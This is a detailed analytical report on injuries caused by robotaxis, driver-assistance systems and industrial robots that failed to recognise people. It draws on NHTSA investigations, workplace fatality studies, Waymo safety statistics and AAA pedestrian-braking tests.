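Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. It relies only on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software that was meant to detect when the cameras' view was too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this the degradation detection system.

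NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crash reports. By 18 March 2026 it was examining nine crashes, one of which injured a person and another of which killed a person. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. These conditions typically include glare and airborne dust. The agency's July 2026 letter to Tesla excludes ordinary rain and darkness, on the grounds that wipers and headlights can deal with them.

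The death occurred in Rimrock, Arizona, on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

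### What the Tesla file leaves open

NHTSA's summary lists the Rimrock death without describing the victim, but Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* identifies the victim as a pedestrian. The published file does not establish what the car's software registered before the crash. The software may have failed to detect the pedestrian, mislabelled them, or started tracking them and then lost them. It may also have recognised the pedestrian correctly but too late to stop, in which case it did not miss a person.

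In the file, NHTSA writes that FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path" in each of a group of crashes. This is poor evidence about whether FSD detected a person on foot, because a lead vehicle is a car travelling ahead, and the sentence directly follows a description of additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses.

The defect NHTSA alleges does not depend on the answer either. The agency is asking whether the software detected that the cameras were impaired and warned the driver in time. A car that warned the driver promptly but then failed to detect a pedestrian would not have this defect, although the pedestrian would be in just as much danger if the driver did not react.

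The agency counts any crash in which FSD was engaged at some point from 15 seconds beforehand until the crash was over, so in some of these crashes the driver may have taken control before the impact.

### Where the Tesla inquiry stands

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which Jalopnik describes as often the last step before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million, and includes six more incidents that may be related.

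Tesla's reply to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, may supply some of the missing evidence. For each crash, the agency asks for the available video, a recreation of what the car's screen would have shown the driver, and drawings of the planned path with the relevant road users. These could show whether the software represented the pedestrian in Rimrock. The agency also asks how far away the system can detect an object in fog, smoke and glare, and how far away it can classify one. If the second distance is much shorter, a car would detect something well before it could label it a person.

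NHTSA also asks about the trade-off between misses and false alarms. It wants details of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including counts of correct and missed detections and any drawbacks Tesla noticed. Another question is why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had good reasons, since drivers learn to ignore frequent false warnings, but a quieter warning is also easier to miss.

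The letter also quotes a Tesla post telling customers that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and raises the question of whether this matches what the system can do. This is relevant to the crashes because NHTSA suspects that some drivers did not know that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the question about false detections to 23 September because Tesla needed more time to gather its supporting studies. The engineering analysis was still open at that point.

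### The child in Santa Monica

By contrast, the car in the January 2026 Waymo collision described earlier apparently did recognise the child who ran out in front of it near a school. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to below 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

The child stood up and walked to the pavement, and Waymo called the emergency services. The car pulled over afterwards, as Cruise's had, but nobody was underneath it.

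NHTSA opened its investigation to determine whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 mph would have stopped a car travelling at √(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph over the same distance. This calculation relies on Waymo's rounded figures and ignores the child's own movement, but it shows that a car can recognise a child immediately and still hit the child because it was going slightly too fast.

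### Which kind of failure each case was

| Case | What the software registered | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Vehicle, unknown object and bicycle in turn | Label kept changing |
| Cruise, impact | Pedestrian, then scattered detections and occupied space | Recognised, then lost |
| Cruise, dragging | A track in the wrong place; legs detected briefly, without a label | Recognised, then lost |
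| Cruise, toddler-sized dummy | Dummy detected | Not a missed person |
| Tesla, Rimrock | Not public | Unknown |
| Santa Monica | Child detected, by Waymo's account | Not a missed person |

The dragging is the hardest case to classify because a position error set the car moving, and position errors alone do not count as missing a person. It belongs with the lost tracks because the car's software no longer represented anyone underneath it when it moved off.

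None of these cases is confirmed to involve a person the software never detected. Such failures may not be rare on the road, though, because they leave no trace in the car's own log. Cruise's log contained more than half a minute of good tracking before the software lost the woman, which allowed Exponent to show that the loss had occurred. For Rimrock, the video that NHTSA has requested from Tesla could provide the separate record an investigator would need to identify a miss.

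## Accidents with factory, warehouse and service robots

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, gripped a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries. The robot lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets. The man worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check that this one was working properly. According to news reports, the robot had mistaken him for a box.

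### What police said about the Goseong death

Asia Business Daily's early report *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* states that police believed the robot's sensor had recognised the man as a box. A day later the police account had changed. An official who spoke anonymously said that the sensors identify boxes, and that security video showed the man near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot. NBC Washington quotes the official as saying this was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

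If the second account is right, the sensor correctly responded to a real box, but the machine could not detect that someone was holding it.

The published reports do not describe the sensor. A light beam would have detected only that something was there, whereas a camera system trained to find boxes could have labelled a man's torso as one. The difference matters less than it seems, because even a perfect box detector would not have protected the man while the arm was moving a real box, though it would have kept the arm still if he had been empty-handed. Neither police account mentions any function for recognising people.

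Police also said that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine, according to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. Even if the man made an error, that would not explain why the arm could move while a technician was within its reach. He was there to check the sensor, which may have required the power to be on.

No later official finding or court judgment on the Goseong death appears to be public, so the best evidence is still what police said in the first two days. Reporters listed the death alongside that of a worker at a milk factory in Pyeongtaek a year earlier. Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident Charges* probably covers the Pyeongtaek case. It reports that prosecutors found too little evidence to charge the dairy company's chief executive.

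### The bottling plant death

A death at a US water bottling plant on 9 December 2015 is documented in more detail. The plant moved pallets with laser-guided vehicles, which are driverless forklifts that navigate using lasers and reflectors placed around the warehouse. Safety sensors scanned each vehicle's path for objects and workers. When they detected either, the vehicle stopped and sounded an alarm until someone removed the obstacle.

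*Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a preliminary report by the Washington State FACE Program, describes what probably happened next. The programme investigates deaths at work with support from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research agency.

Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off pallets at this plant and stuck to the vehicles' forks. If a strip hung into the area the sensors covered, the vehicle treated it as an obstacle. That day an alarm sounded, and a 45-year-old dock coordinator apparently went to pull a strip from under a vehicle's raised forks. He was probably bending or kneeling outside the area the sensors covered. When he removed the plastic, the vehicle resumed its task and lowered its forks, crushing him against its wheel cover.

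Another worker heard noises over the radio, looked into the warehouse and saw him slumped over the vehicle. The vehicle then started moving again, and the other worker ran to it and pressed the emergency stop.

According to the manufacturer's manual, workers were supposed to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. The vehicle would then have stayed still until somebody reset it by hand. Unless the stop was pressed, the vehicle restarted as soon as its path was clear.

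### Why automatic restart was the critical step

The sensors worked, and the vehicle stopped for an object in its path. The danger came from the rule for restarting, which let the vehicle move once its path was clear, even if someone was still at risk.

The vehicle's sensors give the same signal whether the path clears because a worker has walked out of it or because a worker has pulled out a piece of plastic. In the second case, removing the plastic signals the vehicle to move while the worker is still within arm's reach and in danger.

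Automatic restart makes sense in the first case, because a vehicle that needed a manual reset after every passer-by would spend much of the day standing still. The emergency stop was meant to cover the second case, but it worked only if workers remembered to press it every time. Employees told the investigators that plastic strips frequently set off the alarms. Pressing the stop and resetting the vehicle each time would have added two steps to a job that took a few seconds. The investigators do not say why the man skipped these steps, but frequent false alarms make such a shortcut more likely.

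A short delay before restarting, like MiR's two seconds, gives someone time to pull back a hand, but it might not be long enough for a man kneeling under a set of forks to get out.

The investigators' advice was almost entirely about workers' behaviour. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues) lists three measures for employers: put the manufacturer's safety requirements into written procedures, train workers about the hazards, and check that they follow the rules. None of these would change the vehicle, for example by adding a sensor under the forks or requiring a manual reset whenever the obstacle was not a passer-by. The worker died even though state rules already barred employers from letting workers stand under raised forks and signs on the vehicle warned against it, which is a reason to doubt that more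 training would be enough.

The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco failed in a similar way. The wait that Koopman proposed for such cars amounts to a manual reset.

Several older deaths also involved a machine that started while someone was within reach. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes a few of them. In one, a light sensor was accidentally tripped and a robotic platform struck the worker. In another, an injection moulding machine began its next cycle while a worker was on top of its robot, looking for tools. In the first recorded robot death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979, an arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept running. Nobody found the worker for 30 minutes.

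### What the counts cover

Layne searched the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each account to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck or caught the victim. At least 24 happened during maintenance. Where the records described the maintenance, the worker was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

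The number of deaths counted depends heavily on how researchers define a robot and search the records. EHS Today reports that NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne's count of 41 and over a shorter period. Layne believes 41 is probably an undercount, because some records were too brief and the search left out terms such as "manipulator".

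The main US source on serious injuries is the reports that employers file with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of them, and the injuries were mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in broken legs and feet.

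The largest US collection, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), covers injuries of all severities. It contains 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical costs or at most seven days off work. The total is a poor measure of how often robots fail to recognise people, because many of the injuries had nothing to do with a robot's movement. In 202 claims the robot had no power. The 1,076 claims also include 222 cases of overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and 114 falls, slips and trips, which may overlap with those 202.

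South Korea had 1,000 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees in 2021, the highest density in the world. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents there from 2009 to 2019. The robot caught or crushed the worker in 191 of them and collided with the worker in 134. Asia Business Daily cites official Korean figures of 355 casualties, including 29 deaths, from 2011 to 2020.

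| Source | Place and period | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 | 7 |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | United States, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents with severe injuries | 54 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 compensation claims | 937 | 64 (75 unclear) |
| Lee and colleagues | South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | Not given | Not given |

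These series overlap and count different things, so adding them would not give a valid total. For example, an Ohio worker who lost a finger in 2016 could appear in both the second and third rows.

### How many records show what the machine detected

None of these studies reports how many injuries involved a perception failure, and the records they used rarely had enough detail to count them. The Ohio accounts are one to three sentences long. In 33% of the claims, reviewers could not tell whether the robot had power, and in 55% they could not tell whether it was inside a cage. Accounts that omit such basic details are unlikely to describe what the robot's sensors registered.

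A few accounts are detailed enough to suggest how the accident happened. In one Ohio claim, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. Even in this case, it is unclear from the summary whether the vehicle had a sensor that covered the space under it.

Schoonover and colleagues point out that US injury records have no standard code for robots and lack detail on how each accident happened. Both US injury studies could therefore find only cases where someone had written down a suitable word. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* calls for more detailed reports, which would help, but a form that an employer fills in after an accident will probably never be as detailed as the second-by-second logs from Tempe and San Francisco. Many factory robots may keep no comparable record of the people around them, because they have no sensors to detect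 them.

The choice of categories can also hide the machine's part in an accident. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents to unsafe behaviour and 132 to unsafe conditions. The largest single cause, with 148 cases, is "access to dangerous places or parts". An accident in this group could also be described as one in which a robot kept moving because it could not detect a person within reach. Both descriptions may be true, but the choice between them affects whether the response is to train the worker or add a sensor. The NTSB's finding of probable cause in the Tempe crash raises the same difficulty.

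*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) comes closer to counting accidents by mechanism. It grouped 303 accident reports into seven patterns according to which features of the robot, the errors and the workplace occurred together. "Unexpected activation" accounted for more than 60% of the accidents, while "sensor and signal communication errors" became more frequent in later years.

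Unexpected starts and signal errors can have causes other than a robot's failure to detect a person. A colleague may press the wrong button, as happened in June 2023 when a woman was cleaning a robot at a factory in Jangseong, South Korea. A signal error may be a fault between two machines. But in most accidents involving unexpected starts, the robot started moving with somebody in its way, and nothing in the machine prevented it.

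### Robots among the public

All of these counts cover only people at work, so they would not include a child injured in a shopping centre or a pedestrian injured on a pavement.

The best-known case of this kind happened in July 2016 at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, where a Knightscope security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy, causing minor injuries. His parents said it knocked him down and ran over his foot without stopping. Knightscope said the robot swerved to avoid him, he ran backwards into it, and it then stopped.

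If Knightscope's account is right, the robot detected the boy and reacted, though it may have misjudged a toddler's movements. If his parents are right, the robot stopped detecting him once he was on the floor. A robot that detects a standing child can still have a blind spot close to its base, as the forklift did under its forks.

The official series also does not cover injuries to bystanders from delivery robots and humanoid robots, so the absence of such cases is not evidence that they are rare.

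Service-sector figures do not fill the gap either, because most of the 158 service-sector claims in Ohio reflect ordinary factory work rather than robots in shops, hotels or hospitals. Temporary employment agencies accounted for 114 of the claims, and 98 of those workers were injured in manufacturing plants.

Some machines called robots have no perception system that could fail. Schoonover and colleagues describe two injuries with remote-controlled demolition robots. One operator bumped the controller on his waist against the machine, which moved and pinned him to a wall. In the other case, the machine shifted forward and one of its stabilising legs came down on the operator's foot. For these machines, the Washington programme did suggest a technical safeguard, a warning system that would detect when a worker was too close, for instance through a radio tag.

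### The most common failure off the road

The last of the five ways to miss a person, in which the machine never checks for one, is probably the most common in factories. No study has counted these cases directly, so this is an inference from the circumstances of the accidents.

Most of the deaths and injuries involved fixed robots, and Layne judges that most of the US deaths involved traditional industrial models. Such a robot usually works inside a cage that keeps people out. Workers go inside the cage for maintenance, and their safety then depends on someone having cut the power and locked the switch, because the robot may have no way to detect a person beside it. At least 24 of the 41 US deaths and 43% of the Korean accidents happened during maintenance. Another 46% of the Korean accidents happened while the robot was in operation, but typically during irregular tasks such as removing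 debris without stopping the machine properly.

Mobile robots are harder to judge because they usually have obstacle sensors, so some of their victims may be people whom the sensors should have detected but did not. The broken legs and feet in the OSHA reports are consistent with this and with MiR's warning about feet. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* concludes that collision avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs. The man killed at the bottling plant still counts among the people the machines were not equipped to detect, because no sensor covered the space where he was kneeling.

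Wrong labels, which played a large part in the Tempe crash, are probably rare in these accidents because few of the machines label anything. A sensor covering the space under the forks might have saved the man there, but a better classifier would not have. He might also have survived if the vehicle had stayed still until someone had checked it and pressed a button.

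## How often machines injure people they did not recognise

Nobody has published a rate at which machines injure people they failed to recognise, and the public records do not contain enough information to calculate one. The records are detailed enough to estimate a probable upper limit on the rate for driverless taxis, but they provide only rough counts for factory, warehouse and service robots.

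Calculating how often machines injure people they did not recognise requires a count of those injuries and a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or hours a robot spent working near people. Waymo publishes its robotaxi fleet's mileage, but no public dataset counts these injuries for any machine, because doing so requires knowing what the software registered just before each one. That information usually stays in the company's logs, if the machine kept logs at all.

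### What companies must report in the United States

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers and robotaxi operators to report certain crashes. It covers automated driving systems and driver assistance such as Tesla's FSD, which counts as "Level 2" under the order. The resulting database is the only national record of crashes involving self-driving vehicles, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers.

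NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, sets the current reporting rules. They apply if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to its end. A company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a vehicle hitting a "vulnerable road user", a term that includes pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in wheelchairs. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing after the crash. Companies report most of these systems' less serious crashes monthly.

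Every collision with a pedestrian that a company learns of should therefore appear in the database, even if the pedestrian was unhurt. This would help in counting the people the software failed to recognise, but the reports contain little about perception. The order lists nine fields that a company must update when it learns something new, including the severity of injuries and the car's movement before the crash, but none of them records what the software detected or labelled. A company can describe this in the free-text narrative, but that is one of three fields it may ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

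The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a typical narrative from July 2026. A Waymo in Miami Beach stopped for a passenger car, which then made a U-turn and hit a cyclist. The impact threw the bicycle into the front of the stationary Waymo, and the cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo described how each party was moving and mentioned that its car had been yielding to a pedestrian, so the software had presumably recognised that pedestrian. Waymo did not say whether the software had recognised the cyclist. This hardly mattered here because the Waymo was stationary, but a company could describe a collision with a cyclist its software had never detected in much the same way.

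The reports also need a lot of cleaning. NHTSA acknowledges that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, and the reverse. When IIHS researchers analysed reports from 2021 to 2024, they removed hundreds of redundant records. They then discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes, for example because the automation was not engaged or no real crash had occurred.

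NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a response to public comments on the order, describes the reporting as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects. The agency does not intend to turn the database into a source of rates. It declined to collect total mileage or near misses, partly because of the burden on companies. It also declined to require independent verification, which would delay reports. It plans to turn the order into a regulation.

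These choices make sense for an agency that wants to know quickly which crashes to investigate and can demand logs afterwards. But they leave out most of the evidence about people the machines failed to detect. For example, nobody has to report a case in which a pedestrian jumps clear of a car that never detected them.

### What NHTSA counted in the Cruise investigation

An investigation can produce better figures than the crash database. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) summarises the agency's closed inquiry into Cruise's caution around pedestrians. Cruise identified 2,759 reports about how its cars avoided pedestrians and behaved after collisions, and classed 1,113 of them as involving a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those conflicts ended in a collision, and three of the collisions caused an injury.

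Five collisions in 1,113 conflicts is about one in 220. Conflicts are in principle a better measure of exposure than miles, since a car can drive many miles without encountering anyone. But the ratio does not measure how often the software failed to recognise people, because NHTSA does not define a conflict or explain how Cruise found the reports. If Cruise searched its logs for pedestrians, it would have overlooked people whom the software never registered as pedestrians, unless the car hit them.

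NHTSA wrote that in each of the five collisions the car "took avoiding action but was unable to avoid a collision". The October 2023 crash in San Francisco was almost certainly one of the five, because the agency cites that crash's report number and the totals in the file include crashes reported under the Standing General Order.

The description is accurate for that crash, because the car did start to brake just before impact. But a reader who knew nothing else would probably think the car had recognised a pedestrian and could not stop in time, when it had actually lost track of her. The description also leaves out the dragging.

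At least one of Cruise's three pedestrian injuries therefore involved a missed person. What the software registered in the other two is not public.

Cruise's driverless cars had covered a little over five million miles by then, with one known injury to a person they had not recognised. A rate based on a single event is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly one such injury in 200 million miles to one in 0.9 million. The estimate of about one in five million is also likely to be too high, because the crash led to the suspension of the service. Another five million miles without such an injury would have halved the rate.

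### Crashes that Tesla may not have found

NHTSA notes that automated driving systems usually record crashes in detail. Crashes involving driver assistance are harder to track, because the company first has to find out that a customer's car has crashed with the system engaged.

Tesla told investigators that limitations in its internal data and labelling had kept it from identifying and analysing such crashes uniformly. ("Labelling" here seems to mean how Tesla tagged its records, rather than the labels a car's software gives to objects.) NHTSA writes in its *ODI Resume* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the FSD visibility investigation, that this "could have led to under-reporting" during parts of the period it examined.

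The nine crashes in the investigation are therefore a minimum. NHTSA does not estimate how many crashes are missing or what kinds they were. Collisions with pedestrians might be among the easiest to overlook, because they may do little damage to the car and may not set off an airbag. The order does require a company to report crashes it learns of from any source, including news reports and lawsuits. That should catch most deaths, but it is less likely to catch a crash that bruises a pedestrian who never contacts Tesla.

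### Waymo's pedestrian injuries

The best figures for any fleet come from Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its injury crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| People involved, or type of crash | Waymo's injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
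|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | −82% |
| Secondary crashes | 23 | 55 | −59% |

Waymo estimates the figures for human drivers from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the places where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, drivers do not report to the police. For its own fleet, Waymo counts any crash in which its car made contact and anybody was hurt, whoever was at fault, unless its car was properly parked.

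Seven is a small number, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for a count of seven runs from about 3 to 14, and 14 would still be about 85% below the 93 pedestrian-injury crashes expected of human drivers. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the expected number would fall to about 63, and Waymo's figure would still be 89% lower.

IIHS independently checked Waymo's overall record over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, it found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while a small sample from Austin showed a 4% increase. These figures support Waymo's general claim, but they do not cover pedestrians separately and they depend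 on Waymo's own mileage figures.

Outside critics mostly question how far the comparison extends. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reports that experts consider the method credible, but advises scepticism whenever a company studies its own product. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the current data collection system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so researchers cannot calculate comparable rates for them.

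The main limitation of Waymo's figures for counting missed pedestrians is that they do not show what the software had registered in the seven crashes. One of the seven is probably the Santa Monica collision of January 2026, in which, by Waymo's account, the car detected the child immediately. The number of crashes that hurt a pedestrian the software had missed could therefore be anywhere from zero to six or seven.

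The count of seven may leave out some injured pedestrians if the secondary crash category includes people whom another vehicle knocked into a Waymo's path, as happened with a Cruise car.

### What a record without deaths can prove

Deaths are too rare for the same comparison. Waymo does not report them separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. But even a record of no deaths provides some information about a fleet's death rate.

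Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If no event has occurred in N miles, the true rate could still be as high as 3/N, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving N miles without a death is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. At any rate higher than 3/N, the chance of a record without deaths would be less than 5%.

No pedestrian death in a crash with a driverless Waymo appears to have become public before July 2026. Waymo's serious-injury figures also imply only about three crashes in which anyone at all was killed or badly hurt, so the number of pedestrian deaths was at or near zero. If it was zero, the upper limit is:

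3 ÷ 271.3 million ≈ 11 deaths per billion miles

About 7,500 pedestrians died on US roads in 2022, when Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles, a rate of about 2.3 deaths per billion miles. The upper limit on Waymo's rate is nearly five times as high, so its record does not rule out a pedestrian death rate well above the national average. At the national rate, human drivers would kill fewer than one pedestrian on average over the same distance. Waymo would need about 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death before its upper limit fell to the national rate.

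The national rate is a poor match for city driving, however, and Waymo advises against using such averages. Its human benchmark for serious-injury crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. If human drivers in Waymo's areas kill pedestrians at about five times the national rate, 271 million miles without a pedestrian death would be just enough to show an improvement. No local figure for pedestrian deaths is available to check that assumption.

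In August 2026, after the period that Waymo's data cover, an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into a Waymo and died (Ardary, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*, 2026). The Waymo was in the opposite lane, according to CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Counting that death would raise the upper limit from 3/N to about 4.7/N. Whether it belongs in a count of people whom machines did not recognise depends on what the Waymo's software registered, which is not public.

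The limit of 11 deaths per billion miles also applies to pedestrians the car failed to recognise, since their deaths would be included in the count of all pedestrian deaths. The rule doesn't work for injuries, because it requires a count known to be zero. Waymo's cars have been in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, and nobody outside the company can check how many involved a person the car had failed to recognise. The lack of a confirmed case therefore doesn't justify a limit of one injury in 90 million miles (3 ÷ 271.3 million).

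### Who was at fault, and what the car perceived

One way to estimate the role of perception would be to read each crash report and record the cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* applies this kind of review to 78 driverless Waymo crashes, reported between August 2025 and March 2026, that were serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag. This article and the one from the previous September mainly concern who caused the crashes, as their titles indicate. IIHS classified 736 crashes and judged that a person would normally have reported 22% of them to the police.

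None of these analyses gives the share of crashes caused by perception failures. Researchers can judge from the narratives in the reports who hit whom, but seldom what the software had detected, so the reports would not support such an estimate.

Fault is a poor substitute for data on whether a machine recognised the person it injured. Someone assigning fault for the San Francisco crash could reasonably blame the woman and the human driver who hit her first, and leave out Cruise's software. They could also blame a car that had recognised a pedestrian correctly but was going too fast.

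Disengagements, in which a test driver takes over or the software hands back control, are much more common than crashes, but even a reliable figure for the share due to perception could not be applied to injuries. A test driver may take over because the software has mistaken a plastic bag for an obstacle, which is a perception failure that endangers no pedestrian. It is more dangerous when the software misses a pedestrian and the driver does not notice, but then the driver does not take over. A company that classifies any unexpected object under "perception" will also report a larger share than one that puts the same events under "planning".

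To assign a cause reliably, a researcher would need each crash's perception log and separate evidence of where the person was, such as video. Investigators had both for the Tempe and San Francisco crashes.

### Bounds for each type of machine

| Machine | What the public record supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | Probably no more than 7 crashes that injured a missed pedestrian in 271 million miles | What the software registered in each crash |
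| Cruise robotaxis | At least 1 missed-person injury in about 5 million miles | What the software registered in two other injury crashes |
| Driver assistance such as FSD | No rate; an incomplete list of crashes | A full count, the matching mileage and perception data |
| Fixed industrial robots | 34 recorded US deaths in 26 years | Hours spent near workers, and what any sensors detected |
| Mobile workplace robots | 7 recorded US deaths in the same period | The same |
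| Robots among the public | Scattered news reports | Both a count and a measure of exposure |

Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes in 271 million miles work out to one every 39 million miles. Even if the software failed to recognise all seven pedestrians, the upper limit on the rate of such crashes, allowing for chance, is about one every 19 million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have a pedestrian-injury crash about every 2.9 million miles, so its cars injured unrecognised pedestrians far less often than human drivers injure pedestrians for any reason. Including the nine cyclist crashes would raise the upper limit, because software can fail to recognise cyclists too.

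The ceiling does not apply to other robotaxi companies. Cruise had driven only a small fraction of Waymo's mileage when its one known case occurred, though a single event is too few to rule out similar true rates for the two fleets. The ceiling applies even less to driver assistance, because a human driver may or may not prevent an injury after the software misses someone, and the crash counts do not separate these cases.

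The count of workplace deaths understates the harm, because the records probably omit some cases and deaths are only a small part of all injuries. Dividing the deaths by the number of robots installed would give a misleading rate. A caged robot may run for months with nobody inside the cage, and most of the risk comes during the few hours when a technician is within its reach.

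## Tests of which people are missed

Researchers can use controlled tests to count the misses that crash records leave out. On test tracks, they drive production cars at dummies to see whether the cars brake. To audit detection software, they run it on street photographs in which people have already marked the pedestrians, and count how many pedestrians it misses.

Track tests check a complete car, from sensor to brake, using only a few kinds of dummy to represent people. Audits can cover thousands of real people, but they test only software, usually published research detectors rather than a carmaker's own.

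### Four cars, by day and at night

The best-known track tests come from AAA, the American Automobile Association. Its *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) covers four 2019 cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB): a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry. The testers drove each car at a moving dummy five times, according to a U.S. Department of Transportation summary. In 2025 AAA repeated its night test with newer versions of the same four models and added a dummy in high-visibility clothing.

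| Scenario | Speed (mph) | Test year | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing by day | 20 | 2019 | 40% |
| Child darting out from between two cars | 20 | 2019 | 11% |
| Two adults beside the road | 20 | 2019 | 20% |
| Adult crossing just after the car turns right | – | 2019 | None |
| Adult crossing at night | 25 | 2019 | None |
| Adult crossing at night | 25 | 2025 | 60% |
| Adult in high-visibility clothing crossing by day | 25 | 2025 | 95% |

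A collision with a dummy does not prove that the software missed it. In the 2019 daytime runs at 20 mph, every car displayed a collision warning in every run, so each had detected something in its path. In 35% of those runs, the car slowed by an average of 4.4 mph and still hit the adult dummy. Most of these failures therefore came after detection. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Says Pedestrian Detection Systems 'Perform Inconsistently'* reports that at night, however, none of the systems detected or reacted to the adult dummy.

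The results for the child and the right turn are harder to interpret, because any system has little time to react when a child runs out from between parked cars, and a dummy around a corner may enter the camera's view late.

The 2019 systems were mostly ineffective at 30 mph. In the first run with a crossing adult at that speed, three of the four cars failed to reduce the impact speed by even 5 mph. AAA (2019) puts a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death at 47% when the car is travelling at 30 mph, compared with 18% at 20 mph.

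AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) reports that the share of night runs in which the cars stopped rose from 0% to 60%. This is a real improvement, since the models, speed and procedure were the same, but AAA tested only four cars. If it again made five runs with each, 60% means 12 runs out of 20, which could be two cars that always stopped, one that stopped twice and one that never did. A buyer who reads "60%" as the chance that a given car will stop could be badly wrong.

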